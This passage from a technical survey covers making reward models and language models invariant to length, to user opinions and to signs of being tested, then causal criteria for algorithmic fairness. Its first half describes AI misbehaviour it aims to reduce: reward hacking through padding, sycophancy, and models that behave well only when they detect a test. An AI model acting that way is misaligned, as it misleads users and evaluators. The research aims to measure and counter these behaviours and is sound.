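which pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score alone. This nearly eliminated the correlation and gave better answers at a given length. But it enforces only zero linear correlation, so it would also accept a score that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones.

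Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stronger penalty. They sort answers into M bins by length and minimize

−E[log σ(r_w − r_l)] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty therefore pushes the score towards full independence of length.

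The team say they aim for counterfactual invariance, and they acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for it. Independence is necessary only if nothing else links length to the quality of the content, as the earlier independence theorem assumed. In the example, the sound score G is invariant to padding but not independent of length, because more facts make an answer longer. The penalty would push training away from G and towards G − F, which is independent of length. The same can happen when experts write longer and better answers, or when the questions that get good answers also need long ones.

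The penalty doesn't do this damage if length and quality are unrelated in the training data. A developer could arrange this by asking for answers of randomly assigned lengths and checking that the longer ones are no better.

Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. They compared the two versions on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and counted the test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers used the phrase:

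| Reward model | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Independence penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The difference comes from how the team built the data. They placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label caused the phrase. The conditional penalty is therefore the right one, as it was for the film reviews of Veitch and colleagues. If the verdict of "preferred" or "rejected" had to be fully independent of the phrase, it could be correct for at most 70% of answers, by the formula for the doors with a sign that is correct 80% of the time.

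The experiment's numbers are weaker evidence about sycophancy than they appear, because the user in the team's template proposes the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The experiment shows how far a favoured phrase can come to dominate a model's responses, but it doesn't test whether a model agrees with users who are wrong.

For length, they report that both versions gave a better trade-off between win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. As they increased λ, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher, which shows that the correlation changed. To test whether the score had become invariant to length, they would have had to edit answers and score them again.

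Neither version of the penalty was reliably better in their experiments with customer reviews, in which every positive review in the training data mentioned a particular concept. The figures are the accuracy of the trained language models on test reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts:

| Reward model | Film reviews | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 67.0% |
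| Independence penalty | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Conditional penalty | 57.6% | 82.4% |

The team created the correlation the same way in both datasets, so the causal structure doesn't obviously explain the reversal. They leave an explanation to future work.

More recent research still measures invariance by correlation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) checks what it calls causal invariance by averaging the scores of mathematical answers within groups of similar length. These averages can be flat across groups even when the score depends heavily on filler, as G − F does. Corrections can also fail on new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction meant to remove length bias raised one reward model's rank correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark unlike the data used to fit the correction.

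### Training on edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that changes the training data instead of penalizing a correlation. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to respond to these qualities by being trained to prefer the better version.

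To teach it what to ignore, Crome adds pairs of answers that should tie. Most simply, it takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so differences in their length or style should not matter. With Δ as the difference between two scores, the loss is

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The first sum covers the pairs with a preferred answer, and the second covers the ties. Each tie contributes least when Δ = 0. The team set λ to 1.

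RewardBench tests reward models on answer pairs with known preferences. For a model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers at a time, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 81.2%. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial pairs like Crome does, gave 82.5%, and Crome gave 87.8%. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%, and from reasoning, where it rose from 87.3% to 94.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, Crome was less accurate than RRM on difficult chat questions, at 61.7% compared with 64.8%.

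A second benchmark, reWordBench, comes closer to testing invariance because it edits the inputs in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The Gemma model trained with Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, a drop only slightly smaller than RRM's 21.5%. Crome therefore reduces dependence on surface features but leaves much of it in place.

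One reason may be that requiring answers to tie on an unrelated question does not intervene on length. Suppose the score is relevance × (G + 0.5F). On an unrelated question the relevance is zero, so all answers tie as required, but on a real question padding an answer still raises its score.

The team also tried creating ties by editing answers. They paraphrased answers, but a paraphrase can change the content as well as the style. They also rewrote the worse answer in a pair to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style. This version did best on reWordBench, while the ties on unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. A developer who cares most about invariance to edits may therefore prefer the edited ties.

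A simpler option is to change how much each pair counts in training. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a baseline that gives less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is longer improved accuracy on hard test items. This weighting weakens the correlation between length and preference in the data without requiring the final score to be independent of length.

### Cues in the prompt

A prompt can also contain proxies. A user who asks a factual question may say which answer they favour, and the model may agree even when that answer is wrong, which is called sycophancy. Other prompts contain signs that the exchange is a test, and a model that behaves well only when those signs are present is dangerous to deploy.

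These cues are easier to edit than length. The user's opinion is often a separate sentence, so a tester can delete it without changing the question. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) defines a cue as a continuous stretch of the prompt that may influence the model's behaviour. It trains models to say whether their answers would change without the cue, using the answers they actually give without it as the ground truth.

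*Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows why observing a model's answers is not enough to tell whether they depend on a cue. It adds one of five cues to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a professor's opinion, a check mark beside an option, or a claim that the model itself gave that answer earlier. It keeps only questions on which the model gives the suggested answer at least 60% of the time. For each model, the final set has 150 cases in which the answer would have changed without the cue and 150 in which it would not have. The model agrees with the cue in all 300, so a log of cues and answers could not distinguish the two groups.

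The same pairs can serve as training data. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) let the model answer a clean question, add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer, and train the model to give the same response to the longer prompt. Nobody has to supply the correct answers. A second method trains the model's internal activations on the longer prompt to match those on the clean prompt, at the positions after the added sentence where the two prompts have the same text.

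Before training anything, the team tested whether matching activations would help by copying the activations from the clean prompt into a run on the prompt with the cue. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time with the copying, compared with 49% without it. Copying only one layer gave 65%, so the cue's influence appears to pass through many layers.

Training on outputs reduced sycophancy in all five models tested without making them less accurate on ordinary exam questions, and training on activations worked about as well. The measure slightly overcounts sycophancy, because it includes suggested wrong answers that the model would have chosen anyway.

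The method assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. If it doesn't, the method makes the bad behaviour consistent. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. In a related experiment, they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them. Training on outputs worked, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests that looked harmful.

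*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) develops the method further. It treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance and trains a student, which is given the prompt with the cue, to match a teacher that is given the prompt without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four versions of the method on five models and treats 50% agreement with the user as the absence of sycophancy. But a model that always agreed with users on half of the topics and always contradicted them on the rest would also score 50%. Comparing the model's responses to each prompt and to its edited version would show that its answers depend on the user's view.

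### Is it wrong to use a user's opinion?

A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a question has two options, and without the cue the model gives A a 60% chance of being correct and B a 40% chance. A user who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, says B. The chance that B is correct is then

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 61%,

so a model that wants to be right should switch to B. It fails the test because the experimenter, like the prankster with the sign, chose the opinion without regard to the truth.

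Invariance to the user's opinion is still useful on factual questions. A user who asks for a second opinion can combine it with their own, but if the model's answer already includes the user's opinion without saying so, the user will count that opinion twice. This argument doesn't apply when the opinion is part of the question, as when someone asks for a restaurant and says they dislike fish. The developer has to separate these cases from factual questions before training, because a model trained to ignore all opinions would also ignore this user's dislike of fish.

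Deleting the sentence that states the user's opinion also shortens the prompt and may change its tone, so replacing "I think it's A" with "I think it's B" is a cleaner test. Testers should include correct opinions as well as wrong ones, because a model that avoids whatever the user suggests will not appear sycophantic if every suggestion is wrong.

### When a cue is hard to remove

Signs of a test are harder to edit than opinions, because they may be spread over the whole prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes a procedure for small models. A probe of the model's activations flags prompts that the model seems to recognize as tests. Another language model then replaces words typical of tests with equivalents typical of real use. The procedure also changes the model's activations directly, so any resulting change in behaviour can't be attributed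 to the edited words alone. As the title suggests, larger models rely less on format and more on context. Removing the multiple-choice layout may therefore do little to hide a test from them if the situation is implausible.

An edit that removes only some signs of a test makes a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs in which it believes nobody is testing it, and never otherwise. It believes the original prompt is a test 95% of the time and the edited prompt is a test 90% of the time. The edit then raises the misbehaviour rate only from 1% to 2%. A tester would need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the edit removed every sign of a test, the rate would be 20%, and about 40 runs of each would be enough.

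The tester should therefore check that the edit changed how the model represents the situation. An accurate probe can help. Otherwise, finding no difference may only mean that the edited prompt still looks like a test.

### Choosing a criterion for each use

The best criterion for testing a trained policy is invariance to a stated set of edits, checked case by case. To test for dependence on length, the tester adds filler or repetition but no new facts. To test for dependence on a user's opinion, the tester swaps the option that the user favours. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester has to sample each version several times and compare how often each answer occurs. The tester should report the share of cases that changed as well as the average change. The test should also include edits that ought to matter, such as removing a key fact, because a reward model that gives every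 answer the same score passes every test of invariance.

Training can use the same criterion if the edits are reliable. The developer can label an answer and its padded version as a tie, or train the model to answer a prompt containing a cue as it would answer the prompt without the cue. The developer should keep some kinds of edit out of the training data, then use them to check whether the model has learned more than to ignore the edits it was trained on.

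Without reliable edits, the next best choice is to penalize dependence on length among answers of equal quality. This penalizes G − F but not the sound score G. The measure of quality must itself be free of length bias. An automatic check of a mathematical result would be, but raters' labels may not be. If raters give half credit for filler, an answer with 10 units of facts and no filler gets the same label as one with 8 units of facts and 4 of filler. Among answers with that label, the sound score falls as length rises while a score that copies the raters stays constant, so the penalty would favour the biased score.

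A penalty on the overall correlation is suitable only when there is good reason to think length and quality are unrelated in the data.

Training can exploit any measure the developer uses. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, rewarded a model for how sensitive its reasoning and answers were to the text that came before them. The sensitivity measure also responded to length, and the average output length rose to the limit of 2,048 tokens. They prevented this by also computing the sensitivities on shuffled text, which has the same length but little meaning, and removing what the two sets of sensitivities had in common.

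For logs, where nobody can intervene, the auditor should again compare cases of equal quality, using a record of quality that doesn't come from the same raters. Outside changes can also help. If a company limits answer length for a random half of its users, the auditor can compare the two halves' scores, although the limit may remove facts as well as filler. If the correlation between score and length rises but independently measured quality doesn't, the auditor has reason to pad some of the logged answers and score them again. Without access to the reward model, the auditor can't run this test. The logs may then give reason to suspect that the model rewards padding, but they can't rule it out.

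## Which criteria suit fairness: single decisions and repeated ones

In questions of fairness, a correlation can itself be the harm, unlike the harmless correlation between the target-seeker's choices and the sign. Datta and colleagues mention two American cases. Amazon did not offer same-day delivery in black neighbourhoods, and Street Bump, a Boston app that located potholes, concentrated repairs in affluent neighbourhoods. Residents who miss out lack the service whether the provider considered race, a proxy for race, or only something innocent such as the distance to a warehouse, so proving that race had no effect on the decision would not remove the harm.

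Other complaints are about how somebody made a decision. An applicant whom a lender rejected because of her race has a grievance even if the lender approves both groups equally often. Researchers have proposed criteria for both kinds of complaint:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | each group receives each decision equally often | unequal shares, whatever caused them |
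| Equalised odds | the same, among people with the same true outcome | errors that fall more heavily on one group |
| No proxy discrimination | setting a listed proxy does not change how often each decision occurs | the influence of that proxy |
| Counterfactual fairness | a person would have had the same chance of each decision in another group | any influence of the attribute on the person's treatment |

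### Equal rates and equal errors

Demographic parity suits benefits that everyone has an equal claim to, such as road repairs, and cases where nobody trusts the available measure of merit. But it doesn't account for how people differ. A college that admits men and women at equal rates satisfies demographic parity even if it picks the best men and chooses the women at random.

Equalised odds takes the true outcome Y into account. Suppose 50% of the applicants in one group would do a job well, compared with 20% in another. A test passes 80% of the applicants who would do well and 20% of the rest, whichever group they belong to. It satisfies equalised odds, but the pass rates are 50% and 32%, so it fails demographic parity. A pass also means something different in each group, since 80% of those who pass in the first group would do well, compared with 50% in the second. Kilbertus and colleagues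 note that unless the groups have equal base rates, no imperfect predictor can satisfy equalised odds and also give a score the same meaning in both groups.

Equalised odds also depends on Y being the right outcome. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Suppose 10% of residents in each of two districts commit an offence, but the police catch 60% of offenders in the heavily patrolled district and 30% in the other, so arrest rates are 6% and 3%. A perfect predictor of arrests makes no errors in either district, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it flags twice the share of residents in the first district as in the second. If the city then sends more patrols to the first district, the gap in arrests will grow.

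### Berkeley and the influences one accepts

A gap in rates can also disappear when one looks more closely. In 1975 the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues published an analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the six largest departments, 44.5% of the men who applied got in, compared with 30.4% of the women:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
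|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, but only 7% of the women did. If the men had spread their applications as the women did and kept their own admission rate in each department, 30.2% would have got in, almost the same as the women's actual rate. If the women had spread theirs as the men did, 51.6% would have got in, 7 points more than the men's actual rate. Most of that difference comes from department A. The size of the direct effect of sex therefore depends on whether one holds fixed the men's or the women's choice of departments.

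Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a *resolving variable*, meaning one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a chain of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. At Berkeley, the path from sex through department to admission is resolved, but a direct arrow from sex to admission would count as unresolved discrimination.

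"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" describes a sceptical view and a benevolent one. The sceptical view treats every path from the attribute to the decision as a problem unless a resolving variable lies on it. The benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a variable labelled a proxy. The two views therefore differ on unclassified variables. If sex influences applicants' hobbies and an employer's model uses those hobbies, a sceptic objects until somebody justifies their use, while a benevolent auditor allows it until somebody shows what is wrong with it.

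When there are no resolving variables, the sceptical rule forbids any causal path from the attribute to the decision, so it is a causal version of demographic parity. When the true outcome Y is the only resolving variable, the rule is a causal version of equalised odds. Both versions allow correlations that do not come from the causal paths they forbid, so neither would detect every gap in road repairs.

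The label "resolving" is a moral judgement that the Berkeley figures can't settle. Bickel and his colleagues thought that upbringing and education had steered women towards more crowded fields. A department that wants to know whether its own committee is biased can accept the choice of field as given. A government deciding where to fund more places has less reason to, because it can change what makes some fields crowded.

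Men and women within a department may also differ in ways the table doesn't show. If the 108 women who applied to department A were unusually well qualified, an unbiased committee might have admitted more than the 82% who got in.

### The same person in another group

Counterfactual fairness, the criterion used in the earlier result on response incentives, has no list of accepted paths. Kusner and colleagues require that, among people with the same inputs and the same value of the attribute S, each decision be as likely as it would have been if S had been different.

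Their first example is an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let U be aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let S be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, with equal probability. A car's redness is X := U + S, and the expected number of accidents, suitably scaled, is U.

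An insurer that leaves race out will fit the premium 0.8X − 0.4. One that includes race will fit X − S. Take a driver with S = 1 and X = 1.5. To find out what she would have paid with S = 0:

1. Work out her aggressiveness from what is known: U = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
2. Set S to 0.
3. Recompute her car's redness, which is now 0.5, and then her premium.

If the formula leaves out race, her premium would fall from 0.8 to 0 if her race were different. If the formula includes race, her premium is 0.5 whatever her race. So the insurer that ignores race overcharges her because of her race, while the insurer that uses it treats her fairly and predicts accidents better.

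In that example fairness requires no sacrifice, because race has no effect on accidents. In another, prejudiced employers turn down qualified people because of their race, and those who can't find work default on loans, so race is a cause of default. Kusner and colleagues accept that even a perfect forecast of default would then be an unfair basis for lending, since employers have punished these borrowers for something outside their control. A fair lender could use only information that race does not influence, such as the borrower's underlying qualifications, and would lose money on some loans.

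Somebody who treats employment as a resolving variable would let the lender use it. The two positions disagree about who should bear the consequences of the employers' prejudice, and data on loans is not relevant to that question. Counterfactual fairness suits an institution that accepts some responsibility for past injustice, or one whose labels reflect that injustice, while a path-based rule suits an institution that is responsible only for its own conduct.

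### Association plus influence

Both of these approaches need a causal graph of the world, but the definition from Datta and colleagues does not. They say a program has *proxy use* of race if some intermediate result in its calculation is strongly associated with race and also influences the final decision. An auditor can find the association in records and the influence by running the program.

They measure association in both directions. For a result X and an attribute S, the strength is

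1 − [H(X | S) + H(S | X)] / H(X, S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 when each variable determines the other and 0 when they are independent. Influence is the chance that swapping one person's intermediate result for a randomly chosen person's would change the decision.

Suppose there are four equally common postcodes, two all white and two all black. The postcode determines race but not the reverse, so the strength is 0.5. A calculation that tests whether a postcode is one of the two white ones has a strength of 1. If the bank lends only when the answer is yes, the influence is 0.5. A calculation that picks out one white and one black postcode has a strength of 0, so a bank may use it. The rule therefore detects the suspicious use of postcodes without banning all use of them.

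It also detects the earlier bank that hides its pattern by making offers to people who will probably decline. If the bank offers loans to interested people from white postcodes and uninterested people from black ones, its program still contains the question about white postcodes, which has a strength of 1 and an influence of 0.5.

The rule has to examine the program's text because no rule based on inputs and outputs alone would work. Datta and colleagues prove this from four modest requirements. To illustrate, let W and X be fair coins, and let race be S = W xor X. A program that outputs X xor S uses race explicitly. If we remove the race column and the program computes S from W and X instead, it should still count as using race. But its output, X xor (W xor X), always equals W, and a program that outputs W directly should not count, because W by itself is independent of race.

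Under Datta and colleagues' definition, only the long program has proxy use, although both programs make identical decisions. A dishonest developer could therefore rewrite a program to pass. Datta and colleagues assume that the developer cooperates.

Tschantz gives the hard case of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele that predicts who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The allele is associated with race, and the test influences the prediction, but it seems odd to call this proxy discrimination. With the two-way measure, the rule often doesn't flag the test in practice. If half of the patients belong to a group in which 8% carry the allele and nobody else carries it, the strength of the association is only 0.03, because most people in that group don't have the allele. But in a clinic where everyone in one group carried the allele and nobody else did, the strength would be 1 and the rule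 would flag the test, even though it would be just as sound medically.

Datta and colleagues expect cases like this. In their full definition, the calculation identifies possible proxy uses, and a program discriminates by proxy only if a person also judges one of those uses to be inappropriate. They give hairstyle as an example of a variable that US law does not treat as a proxy, however closely it correlates with race.

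### What the law asks

None of these formulas reproduces how courts decide such questions. In the United States, *disparate treatment* covers intentional discrimination and explicit use of a protected attribute, while *disparate impact* covers a neutral practice that produces significantly different outcomes. A gap in outcomes does not settle a disparate impact case, because the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. Tschantz (2022) reports that several legal scholars expect this defence to protect most machine-learning models, because a model that predicts job performance is by design useful to the business.

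Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step could repeal Title VII, the employment statute, which has explicitly provided for disparate-impact claims since 1991 and lets private plaintiffs bring them.

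European law classifies discrimination differently. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that *direct discrimination* requires no intention and that a defendant generally can't justify it. *Indirect discrimination*, like disparate impact, allows a justification. Using a proxy can also be direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, the European Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct discrimination on grounds of sex.

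Weerts and colleagues suggest looking for such cases by checking first whether some criterion in the model is inextricably linked to the characteristic, and then whether the model applies that criterion to somebody's disadvantage. These two steps resemble Datta and colleagues' rule. Weerts and colleagues offer them as a way to find warning signs, and stress that a model could pass both and still be unlawful.

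*Dekker* also shows how much a statistical measure can differ from the legal one. If half of the applicants are women and 5% of the women are pregnant, the two-way association between pregnancy and sex is 0.02, lower than for the sickle-cell test. Any threshold low enough to flag the employer who rejects pregnant applicants would also flag the clinic. The court's concern is that only women can be pregnant, which a one-way measure would show. But it would also flag the harmless pair of postcodes if it were applied to the whole postcode.

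The law can conflict with counterfactual fairness as well. In the United States, leaving a protected attribute out of a model has generally been enough to avoid disparate treatment, as long as nobody chose the other inputs to disadvantage a group. But the fair insurer in the red-car example has to include race in its model. A court could treat that as explicit use of race, even though the purpose is to stop race from raising anyone's premium.

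Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, two legal scholars, define proxy discrimination more narrowly than disparate impact. Under their definition, a neutral variable has to be useful to the firm precisely because of its link with the protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cases:

- An insurer uses membership of a patient support group to predict health costs. Membership is informative because members tend to carry the mutation that causes Huntington's disease. This is proxy discrimination.
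- An employer uses the vocabulary in application letters to predict qualifications. Education improves vocabulary and, on their assumption, also makes people less religious. The model then disadvantages religious applicants, but vocabulary would be just as useful if religion had nothing to do with it. This is not proxy discrimination, though it may still be indirect discrimination.

The definition gives the natural answer in the sickle-cell case. The genetic test would predict the disease equally well among people of one race, so its usefulness doesn't come from race.

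Tschantz shows how one way of checking the definition can mislead an auditor. The auditor adds the protected attribute to the model and, if the model then relies less on the suspected proxy, concludes that the proxy was standing in for the attribute. Suppose two columns are identical and both predict the outcome perfectly. Ridge regression, a method that spreads weight over correlated inputs, gives either column a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when both are present. Whichever column the auditor starts with will therefore look like a proxy for the other. She needs to know how the columns arose to tell which one is the stand-in.

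### Decisions that repeat

A policy that makes decisions every week can be unfair in more ways than one that decides once, because its earlier decisions affect the people it makes later decisions about. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) study this in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, with data from PowerED, a 12-week trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week an algorithm used the patient's reported pain and opioid use to choose between a short automated call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. An algorithm that didn't use ethnicity could therefore underestimate their pain and offer them fewer counsellor calls.

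Under their definition, a policy is counterfactually fair at week t if the patient would have had the same chance of each call in another group, given the same calls in earlier weeks. The definition holds the earlier calls fixed because otherwise the verdict on the new policy would depend on the policy that made those calls. It therefore makes no allowance for calls that a patient unfairly missed. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which requires the same chances after every possible sequence of earlier calls, and note that it would lower the best attainable reward.

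The method estimates what each patient would have reported in the other group. For the first week it shifts the report by the difference between group averages. If one group reports an average pain of 6 and the other 5, a patient in the second group who reports 4 would have reported 5 in the first. Later weeks need the whole chain. Suppose that, after the call she received, the expected next report is half of the last one plus 3 in the first group, or plus 2.5 in the second:

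1. Her expected second report is 0.5 × 4 + 2.5 = 4.5. She actually reports 5, which is 0.5 more.
2. In the first group, her expected second report would have been 0.5 × 5 + 3 = 5.5.
3. Adding the same 0.5 gives 6.

The policy's input is then the pair (6, 5) instead of the report alone. If the estimates are right, the pair would have been the same if she had belonged to the other group, so any policy that uses only such pairs is fair. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the process works the same way every week, the best policy of this kind needs only the current pair. Each reward used in training is an average over the groups, weighted by group size. The system still needs each patient's group to compute the pair.

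The third step assumes that whatever made her report higher than expected would have added the same amount in the other group. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume instead that she would have kept her rank. Suppose first-week reports are evenly spread from 4 to 8 in the first group and from 4 to 6 in the second. A patient in the second group who reports 4.5 is a quarter of the way up, so her counterpart in the first group reports 5. The additive method would give 5.5. In later weeks, her rank is among patients in the same group with the same previous state and call. The rank assumption is weaker, since adding a constant never changes anyone's rank, but using it requires estimating whole distributions, not just averages.

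Both teams applied their methods to the 207 patients whom the algorithm had treated. They report the share of decisions that would have been different in the other group:

| Attribute | 2025: left out | 2025: additive | 2026: left out | 2026: additive | 2026: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
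| Ethnicity | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Policies that used the attribute directly scored between 0.35 and 0.66, so leaving it out removed most of the measured unfairness. The causal methods usually removed some of the rest, but for sex, the rank method did worse than leaving the attribute out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that little unfairness was left to remove and that estimation errors added some.

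Nobody can observe these patients in another group, so the scores rely on estimated counterfactuals. Zhang and colleagues estimated these with their own method, which may favour that method in the results. For ethnicity, the additive method beat leaving the attribute out in the first paper but not in the second, although both used the same patients. Simulations give better evidence because the true counterfactuals are known. In one simulation where the additive assumption was false, the rank method was fairer than every alternative except choosing calls at random, and its unfairness fell as the number of simulated patients grew. However, the rank method earned less reward than the policy that left the attribute out.

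In the real data, the rewards hardly differed. In the second paper, the rank method scored between 57.26 and 57.41, the method that leaves the attribute out scored between 57.36 and 57.49, and random calls scored between 56.92 and 57.04. The standard deviations across repeated runs were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. Because choosing calls well gained so little, the trial can't show how much fairness would lower the reward where the choice mattered more.

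Both methods also treat patients at the same point in each group's distribution as counterparts. This assumption can fail when the data come from a selected population, as it did for the law-school applicants that Fawkes and colleagues studied. If Hispanic patients joined the trial only when their pain was severe, this selection would raise their average report and make the correction too small.

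### Can one change a person's race?

Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to the same person with a different race or sex. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that this comparison rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. On her view, race is a social category made up of the ways people treat and perceive those who belong to it. Changing only a person's skin colour therefore doesn't change their race, but if we change everything that race involves, it is no longer clear that we are comparing the same person.

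Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended this to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to department choice presupposes that sex is separate from its effects, so that someone could change a person's sex and see how the effects respond. They argue that some of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, in which case there would be no separate cause to change.

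Kilbertus and colleagues accept that it is hard even to conceive of intervening on race or gender, and propose intervening on proxies instead. An experimenter can change the name on a job application and learn from the result without settling what race is. This approach works for hiring decisions based on paperwork, but not for the insurer or the opioid trial, where the complaint concerns how belonging to a group shaped the person's whole record. In those cases, "had she belonged to the other group" is best read as a claim about a model: the attribute would have shifted her record in the way the model describes. Such a claim can still be useful, but the model is its only support.

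The model is also open to dispute. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and what counts as close to the actual one. The example of the two lenders with identical records showed that data often can't determine this choice. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) counts it as an advantage that a causal model makes the assumptions behind a notion of fairness explicit. This is an advantage over demographic parity, which rests on unstated assumptions about which differences between groups matter. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and an institution that draws its own causal graph can draw one under which its policy counts as fair. An auditor should at least check whether the verdict changes under the graphs that the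 institution's critics would draw.

### Can everyone do better without the rule?

Another objection is that causal criteria can have bad consequences even if the causal model is accepted. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider people who care about outcomes, such as a college's staff who want both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that, for almost all distributions of applicants, if a policy obeys one of the common causal rules, there is another policy that breaks the rule and that all these people would prefer. Under one prominent rule, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability.

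The reason for the lottery resembles Fawkes and Evans's result about constant functions. If a student with any score might have had any other score in another group, the rule requires the same treatment for every score.

Suppose a college has 100 places and 400 applicants. Of the 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group, 30 are well prepared, as are 150 of the other 300. Well-prepared students graduate 90% of the time and others 50% of the time. On average, a lottery would admit 25 students from the disadvantaged group and produce 68 graduates. If the college instead admitted 26 well-prepared students from that group and 74 from the rest, it would have 90 graduates and a slightly more diverse class. Anyone who values more graduates or more diversity, and objects to neither, would prefer the second policy.

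One reply is that the theorem covers only outcomes. A rejected applicant who would have been admitted as a member of another group may object to that difference in treatment in itself, and a larger number of graduates gives her no reason to drop the objection. Defenders of procedural rights in other areas accept similarly worse outcomes to protect those rights.

The other reply is that the theorem covers "almost all" distributions, which leaves room for exceptions. Suppose the disadvantage lowers the score of every member of the group by exactly 10 marks, and a student's chance of graduating rises with the score in the same way in both groups. A counterfactually fair college adds the 10 marks back and admits the students with the highest totals. It therefore takes the best-scoring students in each group, with a lower pass mark for the disadvantaged one. No other choice of 100 students would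 increase either the expected number of graduates or the number admitted from the disadvantaged group without reducing the other. This distribution is an exception in the theorem's sense because, if the 10 marks varied at all from student to student, another choice could increase one number without reducing the other. The additive method for the opioid patients assumes this same uniform effect. A designer who relies on that assumption to make a fair policy useful should therefore have evidence that the disadvantage is about the same for everyone.
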